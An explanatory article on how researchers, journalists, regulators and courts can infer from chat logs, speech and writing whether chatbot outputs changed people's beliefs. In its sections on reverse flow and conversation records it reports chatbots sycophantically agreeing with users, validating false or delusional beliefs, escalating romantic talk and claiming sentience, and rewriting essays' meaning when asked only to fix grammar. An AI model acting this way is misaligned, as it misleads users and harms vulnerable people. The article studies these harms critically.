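# Detecting from external traces whether AI outputs influence what people believe

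## What influence on belief means and why it cannot be observed directly

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on subjects such as politics, health and money, and people who read the answers sometimes come to believe them. Developers, researchers, journalists, regulators and courts have reasons to find out when this has happened. They cannot observe a reader's beliefs directly, so they have to work from external traces such as chat logs, words and claims that reappear in what people say and write, citations, payments and permissions. Here, "verifier" means anyone who tries to establish influence from such traces.

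Suppose a city's transport official asks a chatbot whether a planned congestion charge will work, and it answers that the charge will fail because drivers will divert into residential streets. A month later, she predicts at a public meeting that the charge will fail and gives the same reason. The timing and the matching argument are consistent with the chatbot having influenced her, but they don't show that it caused her belief. She may have held this view for years, or she may have read a consultant's report that was also in the model's training data. Or she may privately think the charge would work, and be speaking for a mayor who wants it dropped.

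### From output to trace

A verifier can find out that the chatbot changed the official's mind only if a chain of events takes place. The model produces an output, which is any statement or text. The official then comes into contact with the output, directly or through somebody who passes it on, and this contact is called exposure. Uptake happens if she comes to believe the output's content, or to believe it more strongly. She then acts on the belief, and her action leaves a trace, which is a record or an act that other people can observe.

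Any step between an AI's output and a person's belief can fail. An aide may ask the chatbot the question and forget to tell the official the answer. If he does tell her, she has been exposed to it, but her own account has no record of it. People also misread AI responses. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 adults in the United States to mark on a slider how far they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, then showed them an AI response and let them move the slider. Participants misidentified which side the response was on in 9.8% of trials. They moved away from the response's actual side in 19.3% of trials, and away from the side they thought it was on in 12.2%.

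Later in the chain, the official may believe the forecast but never mention it, or mention it only in private. A trace can also appear without the belief, as when a speechwriter drafts her remarks with the chatbot and she reads them out. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and finding one doesn't show how much of the chain occurred.

### The missing half of the comparison

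Write Y for the official's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the charge will fail. Y(1) is her confidence on the day of the meeting, given that she read the chatbot's answer. Y(0) is what her confidence would have been on the same day had the answer never reached her. The influence of the output on her is the difference:

influence = Y(1) − Y(0)

Statisticians call the two quantities potential outcomes. She read the answer, so Y(1) actually occurred, however hard it is to measure. Y(0) is a counterfactual, the outcome if she had not read it, and even a perfect brain scanner could not measure it. For a colleague who never saw the answer, the counterfactual is Y(1) instead.

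Her confidence before the conversation is not a reliable substitute for Y(0), because other events can also affect what she believes. Suppose her confidence was 50 before the conversation and 80 on the day of the meeting. If a damning traffic forecast came out in between and would have raised it to 80 anyway, the influence of the output was zero. An output can also have influence when her confidence stays the same. If good news about a similar charge in another city would have lowered her confidence to 30, and the chatbot's answer kept it at 50, the influence was 20 points.

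The definition also needs to specify an alternative to using the chatbot. Without the chatbot, the official might have done nothing, searched the web, or asked a colleague who would have given her the same forecast. If the alternative is asking that colleague, Y(1) and Y(0) are equal and the influence is zero, even though she read and believed the chatbot's answer. That is the right result for a verifier who wants to know what difference the technology made, but not for one who wants to know where this particular belief came from.

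The choice of alternative matters in real experiments. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had people debate a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers had set to oppose each participant's view. A comparison group read a fixed opposing statement and could search the web. On a five-point scale the opinions of those who debated the standard chatbot changed by 0.87 points on average, and the readers' by 0.75. Conversation therefore added about 0.12 of a point to what a static text did. How much it added to no opposing argument at all, the experiment cannot tell, because everybody got one. (The averages also count movement in either direction, so they include people who merely answered a little differently the second time.)

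Experiments can estimate an output's average influence on a group, but not its influence on each person. If chance decides who sees the output, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so the difference between their average beliefs estimates the average influence. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people can report on their own thinking, describes a small study in which students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for instance, a detergent. Over eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the share of students who gave the target word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Roughly half of the cued students who gave a target word would therefore have given it anyway, but the data can't be used to identify them. A verifier with one official and one speech has the same problem, and also has no comparison group from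 which to estimate an average.

### Asking the person

The official's own account of what changed her mind may not settle the matter. Much of Nisbett and Wilson's review is evidence that people are bad at identifying what influenced them. In one study, which they presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its effect when the interviewer raised it.

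In an older experiment, the psychologist Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. He casually set one of the cords swinging, and typically within 45 seconds the participant tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even under persistent probing, slightly less than a third reported the swinging cord as a hint. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a cue he had found to be useless. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

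Persuasion can also make people forget that they ever held a different opinion, which makes the verifier's task harder. In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, cited by Nisbett and Wilson, high school students gave their opinions on busing to integrate schools. One to two weeks later, they discussed the issue in groups with a fellow student who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued against whatever the rest of the group believed. Most of the students who had favoured busing then opposed it. On average, they recalled having opposed it from the start, even though the experimenters had warned that they would check the answers against the original forms. No student reported that the discussion had changed his position. An official persuaded by a chatbot in this way would sincerely tell a verifier that it had only confirmed what she always thought.

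Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked what influenced them do not inspect their own thinking, but judge which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects for ratings of intelligence, but only −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Outsiders who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such details would affect them, were about as accurate on every rating, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate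 than an outsider's guess.

The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson admit. They picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong, and a shopper who denies the effect of position may just not want to look silly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article's legacy mixed, because it was very widely cited but no empirical research programme was then continuing it. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, places it at one pole of a polarised debate, with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon at the other. A recent philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that sceptics test people's knowledge of what caused a decision and then draw conclusions about their knowledge of the deciding. That may well be right about introspection,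 but it is little help to a verifier, who wants to know what the cause was.

Courts and regulators will still ask people what influenced them, and reasonably so, since testimony is often the only evidence of uptake. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expect it to be accurate when the real cause was noticeable and plausible and had few plausible competitors. Someone who had never heard of traffic diversion, read about it in a chatbot's answer and rewrote a briefing that afternoon is well placed to name the cause. An official who has seen twenty articles on the subject and is asked a month later would find this harder, because people rely more on stock explanations as the delay grows.

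Recent experiments with AI provide some support for trusting self-reports. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI arguments, people who rated their own expertise as low reported more influence, and their behaviour was also more susceptible. Noticing the influence did not protect participants, whose rankings moved even though they reported feeling more influenced. Wu and colleagues asked after each trial how much the AI had influenced the decision. The average answer was 66.6 out of 100 for factual claims and 54.5 for opinions, and measured beliefs had also moved further on factual claims, by 15.4 points against 10.9. But the researchers had predicted that ordering before they ran the study. An outsider could therefore have guessed it, so by Nisbett and Wilson's test it is not evidence that participants were aware of the influence.

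It is more promising to ask people what they believe and use the study's design to identify the causes. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own current evaluations better than observers do. But researchers have to collect the "before" answer before the exposure, because people can misremember their earlier beliefs, as the busing students did.

### Believing and accepting

Even if the official relies on the chatbot's forecast in her speech and her budget, she may not believe it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief, an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a voluntary policy of using it as a premise in decisions and arguments. A defence lawyer can accept her client's innocence throughout a trial while doubting it. Michael Bratman added that a person may have practical reasons to accept a claim in one context but not in another,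 whereas belief does not vary with context in this way.

A verifier can usefully define acceptance a little more broadly than usual, to include acting on a statement or letting it stand without necessarily believing it. An official who pastes a forecast into a briefing because the briefing is due has accepted the forecast in this sense. The document would look the same if she had believed it.

How much this matters depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the main positions. Representationalists hold that believing something means having a mental representation of it that the person can draw on in inference and planning. Traditional dispositionalists hold that it means being disposed to act as though the thing were true, such as by assenting to it, relying on it, and showing surprise if it turns out false. On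 the dispositional view, the official's speech and her refusal to pay for the cameras manifest the pattern that makes up her belief, so traces partly constitute the belief. On the representational view, they are evidence of an inner state that could in principle exist without them or be absent despite them.

The standard objections to dispositionalism also apply to inferring beliefs from traces, even though the view seems to help verifiers. Two people who both believe that it will rain behave differently if one of them likes getting wet. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. Many recent dispositionalists answer by also counting private dispositions, such as what a person would feel or silently say to herself, but those leave no external trace. On either view, a verifier needs to observe many acts in varied circumstances, including some in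 which the official has nothing to gain from acting as she does.

Under either view, a verifier could establish beyond doubt that the official believes the charge will fail and still not know whether she would have believed it without the chatbot.

### Common source, selection and reverse flow

When a person's statement matches a model's output, three explanations compete with influence, whatever kind of trace is in question.

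A common source is an earlier text or fact from which both the model and the person drew the same statement. Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar case in which two people begin humming the same tune at the same moment, perhaps because something around them set off the same association in both, and each finds the coincidence mysterious. Models learn from enormous amounts of public writing, some of which officials also read. If a consultant's report warned about residential streets two years ago, we would expect the chatbot and the official to agree even if they had no contact. The match is evidence of influence only to the extent that it is more probable with influence than without, and the ratio of those two probabilities depends heavily on how distinctive the shared detail is.

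Selection is the tendency of people who already lean towards a view to seek out material that supports it. A sceptic of the charge is more likely to ask a chatbot what could go wrong with it. Jiang and colleagues, summarising decades of work on persuasion, note that people preferentially seek, interpret and remember information that confirms what they already think. Agreement can be common even when people don't choose the material. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, participants received claims at random and already agreed with the AI in 63.3% of trials before they saw its response. Afterwards they agreed in 80.0%. A verifier who saw only the final answers could not tell that most of this agreement existed beforehand. Even the 16.7-point rise may overstate the influence, because no group rated the claims a second time without an AI response.

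Selection poses another problem. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Eder and colleagues found that opinions changed most among people whose chatbot opposed their view and least among those whose chatbot shared it from the start. If that holds generally, statements that match a model's output will be most common where the model changed opinions least. Excluding every case of prior agreement would still be a mistake, because in 28.7% of Wu and colleagues' trials, participants who already shared the AI's position became surer of it, which was the most common pattern. An official whose confidence rises from 55 to 80 because a chatbot endorsed her hunch may have been strongly influenced, even though her public position would be the same as before.

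With reverse flow, the user leads the model to the statement. The official types that she worries about residential streets, and the chatbot's answer develops the worry. Models have a documented tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, which is known as sycophancy. Jiang and colleagues measured how far both sides moved, having the model rate its own position after each debate. In the standard version, the model moved by 1.19 points on the five-point scale, against 0.87 for the human participants. When the model also had personal information about the participant, the figures were 1.48 and 0.93. The gap between person and model narrowed mainly because the model moved in 89 of 166 conversations, and mainly because the person moved in 36. The paper's three group sizes add up to 249 although it states a sample of 259, but the asymmetry is large enough to hold despite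 this discrepancy. By the end of a long conversation, a close match between the user's opinion and the model's output may be largely due to the user's influence on the model.

Each of these explanations calls for different evidence. To test for a common source, a verifier needs dates and details that the official could not have found elsewhere. To test for selection, the verifier needs a record of what she believed before she asked. To test for reverse flow, the verifier needs to know whether she or the AI raised the idea first. Few verifiers can get all of this evidence. The table shows what each can usually get, though legal powers differ between countries. A researcher who randomises exposure can estimate Y(0), but only as a group average.

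| Verifier | Output and exposure | Uptake | Action and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Holds the output and knows which account received it, but not who read it | Can only guess from later messages | Sees what users do inside the product |
| Researcher running an experiment | Controls both | Can ask about beliefs before and after | Sees little beyond the end of the study |
| Journalist | Depends on somebody handing over the conversation | Can interview the person afterwards | Sees public statements and documents |
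| Regulator | Can demand company records where the law allows | Rarely has any direct evidence | Sees filings and complaints |
| Court | Can order the parties to produce records | Hears testimony, usually long after the event | Sees what the parties put in evidence |

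## Conversation records and who can read them

Of the traces an AI's output can leave, the stored conversation is closest to uptake. If the transport official discussed the congestion charge with a chatbot, the record gives a verifier information that her speech a month later would not. It contains the exact words of the forecast, the time she received it and whatever she typed in reply. It may also show what she thought beforehand, because people's questions often reveal their opinions. If she opened with "Won't drivers just divert into side streets?", she had that worry before the chatbot mentioned it.

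Conversation records identify an account but not the person typing, and most people don't tell a chatbot when they change their minds. If an official closes the window without replying, the record is the same whether they believed the answer or thought it was nonsense. A verifier working from conversations can count only the people who typed out what they had come to believe or what they did about it.

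### Searching 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, made the first large-scale attempt to count three kinds of harm to chatbot users. In reality distortion, the user comes to hold false beliefs. In value judgement distortion, the user adopts moral judgements that are not really their own, and in action distortion, the user acts against their own values. The researchers looked for these harms in a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

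Language models read the conversations, partly to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as requests to debug code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the original set. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

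These ratings measure only whether an exchange could distort the user's beliefs, not whether it did. In one example the researchers wrote to guide the model, a user claims to predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and wants to invest their life savings, and the AI replies that this could be a genuine edge. The example counts as severe whatever the user does next. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

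Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for evidence that the distortion had really happened, or been "actualised". The table lists the evidence required and how often Opus found it.

| Distortion | What the user has to say in the conversation | Share of all conversations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | That they have adopted a false belief or become surer of it, have acted on it, or regret having believed it | 0.048% (0.045–0.052) |
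| Action | That they did something because of the AI, and also that they regret it, resent it or see that it went against their own judgement | 0.018% (0.016–0.021) |
| Value judgement | That they took over a moral view from the AI, and also that they now regret or disown it | None found |

The percentages correspond to about 720 and 270 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a modest volume for the largest chatbots, the first rate would mean 48,000 cases daily, though other chatbots may well have different rates.

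Opus was instructed to count "I'm convinced now" as belief, but not "That makes sense." A plan to quit a job did not count as an action, and Opus had to answer "unknown" when in doubt. Some of the users it identified had come to believe that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. In the typical case of action distortion, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted sending it.

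These criteria are much narrower than uptake. A user whom Claude persuades of something true doesn't count, however explicit the change of mind. The official's new belief about the congestion charge probably wouldn't count either, since nobody can yet say it is false. The figure of 0.048% estimates how often people visibly adopt or deepen a false belief in a conversation with Claude, so we can infer very little from it about how often Claude changes people's minds.

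For actions and value judgements, the user must also have second thoughts, which probably explains much of the empty result in the last row. A person would have to adopt a moral view, realise that it was not their own, and return to the same conversation to say so. The classifier seems able to flag such cases, because the paper reports their approval rate in a separate sample of conversations that users rated thumbs up or down.

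### Missed cases

Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actualised distortion are probably lower bounds. Some people act on what the AI told them and never come back to report it. Others come back in a new conversation, but privacy restrictions limited the analysis to single transcripts, so the two conversations could not be linked. Some never notice that anything went wrong. Most users with actualised reality distortion kept their false beliefs, and in the sample of rated conversations they gave a thumbs up more often than the average user.

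The first filter also discards some relevant conversations. When the researchers ran it on 5,000 rated conversations, it removed 11.7% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe potential for distortion.

All of this pushes the estimates down. They are lower bounds, however, only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms, and the researchers did much less to measure false alarms. They did check the ratings of potential against a human labeller, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74.3% of the time and came within one level 96.3% of the time. (The second figure is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Somebody who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe".)

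The researchers made no such comparison for actualised distortion. They revised the instructions until the model's answers agreed with their own judgement on a handful of positive examples. They argue that if the classifier were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many while scanning for those examples. This is a reasonable argument against a very high rate of false alarms, but real cases are so rare that even a modest rate would distort the count. The paper's breakdown of moderate and severe reality distortion potential draws on 7,200 conversations. If the sample contained only those, false alarms in 5% of them would make up half of the 720 actualised cases. The confidence interval doesn't account for these errors, because it covers only the chance variation in which conversations were sampled.

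### Role-play, exaggeration and earlier beliefs

A user who types "I know they are watching me" may be writing a spy story. The instructions to Opus exclude role-play and fiction, but a model reading a transcript cannot always recognise them. The best evidence on how often models misread messages in this way comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, label 391,562 messages from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They revised its instructions many times to help it distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and set a stricter threshold for labels about harm. Two of the researchers then read every message labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels (85%), but only 82 of the 133 violent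 ones (62%).

That error rate shows that someone still has to read the flagged cases, even when the instructions are careful. The rate itself can't be applied to Sharma and colleagues' study, which used a different model and looked for different things. Sincerity was often hard to establish on Claude.ai too. In one group of conversations where users treated the AI as a romantic partner, they explicitly called the relationship real in just over half.

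People also exaggerate. Someone who writes "You've opened my eyes" may have changed their mind or may just be ending the chat in a friendly way. One of Sharma and colleagues' published summaries gives "this makes so much sense" as a sign that users had adopted a belief, although the instructions treat almost the same phrase as polite engagement. The summaries paraphrase what users wrote, so the label may have been based on different words. Reported actions are better evidence, since people have less reason to invent a cancelled subscription or a quarrel with a neighbour, but nothing in the transcript confirms them.

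Errors about beliefs that users already held are the hardest to exclude. Under the instructions, a false belief counts as actualised distortion whether it is new or has deepened, so a user who thanks Claude for confirming what he always suspected is included. Such users are probably common. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion potential arose mostly from Claude validating users' existing beliefs, and seldom from Claude inventing falsehoods. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, which is close to reverse flow.

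These records also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A man who suspects his neighbours at the start of a conversation and is certain of their guilt by the end might have become certain anyway. Delusions involving technology are much older than chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a classic 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

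A similar difficulty affects one of Sharma and colleagues' results. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, actualised distortion was more frequent when the user was emotionally attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. Perhaps these users are easier to influence, but people who confide in a chatbot also tell it more about what they believe and do, which leaves more evidence for a classifier to find.

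### Donated logs

A random sample of single transcripts can give a rate, but it cannot be used to follow a person over time, as donated logs can. Moore and colleagues obtained the chat histories of 19 people, containing 4,761 conversations. Some of these users had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within a few months. The researchers recruited participants through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists had investigated and corroborated events that several participants described, and interviews with many of the participants were consistent with their logs.

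Long records also preserve the order of events. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This suggests that the chatbot was often following the user's lead. But these figures compare the chatbot's behavior with its usual rate across all the logs, and romantic messages tend to come in long runs, so some of the increase would appear no matter who started the romantic talk.

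These detailed records come only from people with bad outcomes. Participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers then dropped logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Every remaining participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. But there is no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so we can't tell whether treating the chatbot as sentient set these participants apart. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative.

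Other ways of finding cases have other biases. Moore and colleagues describe a study in which Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That method finds people who are ill enough to be in treatment and whose psychiatrist thought the chatbot worth noting. The choice of sample can also greatly change the measured rate. In *Who's in Charge?*, actualised reality distortion reached about 1% of the rated conversations in August 2025, about 20 times its rate in the random sample that December. Part of the gap may be a real difference between the months, but people are also more likely to rate a conversation that went very well or very badly.

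Donated logs can also be used to test other chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses 677 conversation histories cut from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The researchers had newer models write the next replies and compared them with the original chatbot's. The newer models still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. This method can estimate what a different chatbot would have told these users, but not what they would have gone on to believe, because their own messages stay fixed.

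### Access to the records

Developers hold by far the most conversations, but they may not be free to read them. No human at Anthropic looked at the raw transcripts in the December sample. The researchers worked from ratings and from summaries that a model had written to conceal individual users, and they noticed during development that the summaries were not always accurate. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the team had to use rated ones to study changes over the previous year. Outsiders have even less access. Sharma and colleagues published their instructions, so another company could repeat the method on its own chatbot, but the paper contains no raw user data, so readers can't check whether the 720 cases were genuine.

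Researchers outside the companies therefore depend mostly on consent. Moore and colleagues needed an ethics board's approval, and the Human Line Project removed identifying details from its members' logs before sharing them. Moore's team argues that companies should deposit anonymised records of harmful episodes in secure repositories, along with borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. These borderline cases would be especially useful for studying influence, because they could supply the comparison group that donated logs lack.

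Litigation can make a named person's conversations public. In November 2025, according to Moore and colleagues, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. A user or a bereaved family can submit their copy of the logs, and a court can order a company to produce relevant records that they lack. People who knew the user before the conversations began can also testify about the user's earlier beliefs, providing evidence that no transcript contains. But lawsuits, like donated logs, come from cases of harm, and each side will quote the passages that help it. Whether a chatbot's conduct amounted to manipulation is a separate legal question.

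Journalists have used freedom-of-information law to obtain conversation records. In January 2025 someone asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the complete ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The department withheld it, according to DSIT's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). A narrower request in February covered only what he had typed and received in his capacity as secretary of state. The department released those records on 11 March, according to DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), and *New Scientist* broke the story. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and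 podcasts*.

Such a disclosure is strong evidence of exposure because it pairs a minister's question with the answer he received. But asking why small businesses are slow to adopt AI does not show whether Kyle believed the explanation, so the disclosure is poor evidence of uptake. A verifier would have to look for that in what he said and did later.

This kind of access is also fragile. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that ministers' web searches have stayed private on the grounds that a search produces no new information. That reasoning has not kept chatbot conversations private, but they can be released only if someone has kept them. Thousands of civil servants use Redbox, the government's own chatbot, and departments told *New Scientist* that they do not retain what staff type into it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025).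 If so, an official who uses Redbox leaves journalists less to request than a minister who uses ChatGPT.

In the European Union, researchers may soon have a legal claim to some of OpenAI's data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, allows researchers vetted by a national regulator to request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and for a long time it was unclear whether a chatbot could be one. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reported in February that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold for designation, but that the Act's definition of a search engine did not obviously cover a service that composes answers instead of listing links. The Commission designated ChatGPT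 as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that this was the first such decision about an AI chatbot and that it gave OpenAI four months to comply.

The data-access rules therefore apply to a chatbot, but they may not cover the conversations that a verifier would most like to read. The Commission designated ChatGPT a search engine because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. OpenAI could argue that a long personal exchange in which someone describes their beliefs is not search. The Act also lets a company seek changes to a data request that would endanger confidential information, and private chats are among the most sensitive personal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026),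 in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions raised by the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service. The decision covers only ChatGPT, so it does not entitle researchers to the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

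## Words that people pick up from models

Vocabulary is the best-measured trace of AI influence, partly because anyone can count the words in published text and recorded speech, whereas few researchers can read private conversations. Models also overuse certain words, which makes their influence easier to measure. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, used words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase" far more often than human writers did. Older texts and recordings show how common each word was before the release, which is when any change should begin.

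Researchers have since looked for such words in scientific papers, political speeches, company documents and the news. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that AI-associated words became more common in news writing, while matched baseline words did not. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found shifts in only slightly over a thousand of the 20,000 most common English words.

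### Why writing is weak evidence

Suppose the transport official's next briefing promises to "delve into the intricacies" of traffic diversion. She may have picked up the phrase from a chatbot, or the chatbot may have written the briefing. For a growing number of texts, nobody can tell whether a person produced the words, a problem that Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) call "human-authorship indeterminacy" in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, which implies that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts went through a language model. A separate analysis of papers up to September 2024 estimated that the share of model-modified content had reached 22% in computer science.

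In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-generated text to match their personal style but did not often remove the words associated with AI.

The arguments in a text may not be the writer's either. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models changed the meaning of student essays written in 2021, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The corrected version kept this conclusion but reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

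Totals across many texts have a different weakness, because they can obscure large differences between groups. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. Use of 56 words that models overuse rose about 14% above its earlier trend. Among 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, the largest rise was about 7%. Relative to matched words, use of the 56 words rose about 29% on the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, and it did not change on the most edited third. Liu could not observe who used a model, so the reason for the difference is unknown. Perhaps people on the heavily edited sites used ChatGPT less, or perhaps the habit of editing affected which words they posted.

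Judging a single text by its vocabulary is riskier still. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) estimates that a reviewer who takes one LLM-associated term as evidence of AI use almost always has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. It suggests that some authors may have learned these terms by using a model often or by seeing them in other people's papers. A word count can't distinguish authors who picked up the vocabulary this way from those who pasted it in.

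### Finding unscripted speech

People can't paste text into spontaneous conversation, so in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes.

The researchers began with about 1.4 million English-language episodes and tried to remove the scripted ones in two stages. First, they used software to separate the voices in ten minutes from the middle of each episode, and kept only episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges. This did not exclude people reading a script to each other. In the second stage, three research assistants who did not know the purpose of the study rated clips from 399 episodes on a four-point scale from clearly scripted to clearly spontaneous.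 They judged only by disfluencies such as filler words, hesitations and self-corrections, with about five in 30 seconds as the border between scripted and spontaneous. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings and kept the episodes it scored above 3. It was about 90% accurate on recordings it had not been trained on, so some scripted material probably remains.

They transcribed every episode with the same software, because "um" had become suspiciously common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably when YouTube changed its transcription model. They also used another language model to check the meaning of the words most typical of ChatGPT, since a raw count of "swift" includes Taylor Swift, a programming language and a banking network.

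### Scoring a model's preference for a word

To find out which words ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues had GPT models edit texts that people had written, with instructions such as "Please polish this text". For each word w, they then compared the share of documents containing it before and after the edit:

p(w) = (documents containing w + 1) / (all documents + 1)

score(w) = ln[p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)]

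The added ones avoid taking the logarithm of zero when a word never occurs. If a word appears in 1% of the human texts and 20% of the edited ones, its odds rise from about 0.01 to 0.25, and its score is about 3.2. A score of zero means the model uses the word as often as people do. "Delve" scored above 4, so editing multiplied its odds by more than 54.

The result varies with the texts, the model and the instruction, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the mix of these in real use. The researchers therefore calculated each score under 1,000 random mixes and took the median. The main analysis used scientific abstracts and three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo), so the scores measure how these models edit academic prose. ChatGPT may favour somewhat different words when it answers everyday questions.

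### Estimating speech without ChatGPT

"Delve" might have become more common after November 2022 even without language models, so a verifier needs to estimate the counterfactual, as with the official's confidence in the congestion charge. Yakura and colleagues did this with the synthetic control method, which economists developed to study policies that affect a single state or country. The method combines several unaffected cases into a stand-in for the affected one. Here the affected case is "delve", and the stand-in is a combination of other words, called donors.

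Let D₁(t), D₂(t) and so on be the shares of episodes in month t that contain each donor word. The synthetic version of "delve", S(t), is a weighted average of the donors on a logarithmic scale:

log S(t) = w₁ log D₁(t) + w₂ log D₂(t) + … + wₙ log Dₙ(t)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The fitted weights are those that bring S(t) as close as possible to the observed frequency of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The same weights are then used to calculate S(t) for the months after the release, and the estimated effect is the gap between the observed frequency and S(t).

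The donors with the largest weights were "arc" (0.236), "dose" (0.198) and "convey" (0.161). To keep the arithmetic short, the example below uses only these three, with their weights scaled up to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 so they sum to 1. The frequencies are invented.

| Share of episodes containing the word | arc | dose | convey | Synthetic "delve" | Observed "delve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.74% | 1.7% |
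| Autumn 2022 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.12% | 2.1% |
| Early 2024 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 2.47% | 3.2% |

For early 2024, the calculation is 0.40 × log 2.4 + 0.33 × log 3.3 + 0.27 × log 1.8 = 0.392, which gives a synthetic figure of 10^0.392 = 2.47%. The observed figure of 3.2% is 30% higher. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT the whole 52% rise from 2.1% to 3.2%, even though the donors rose as well.

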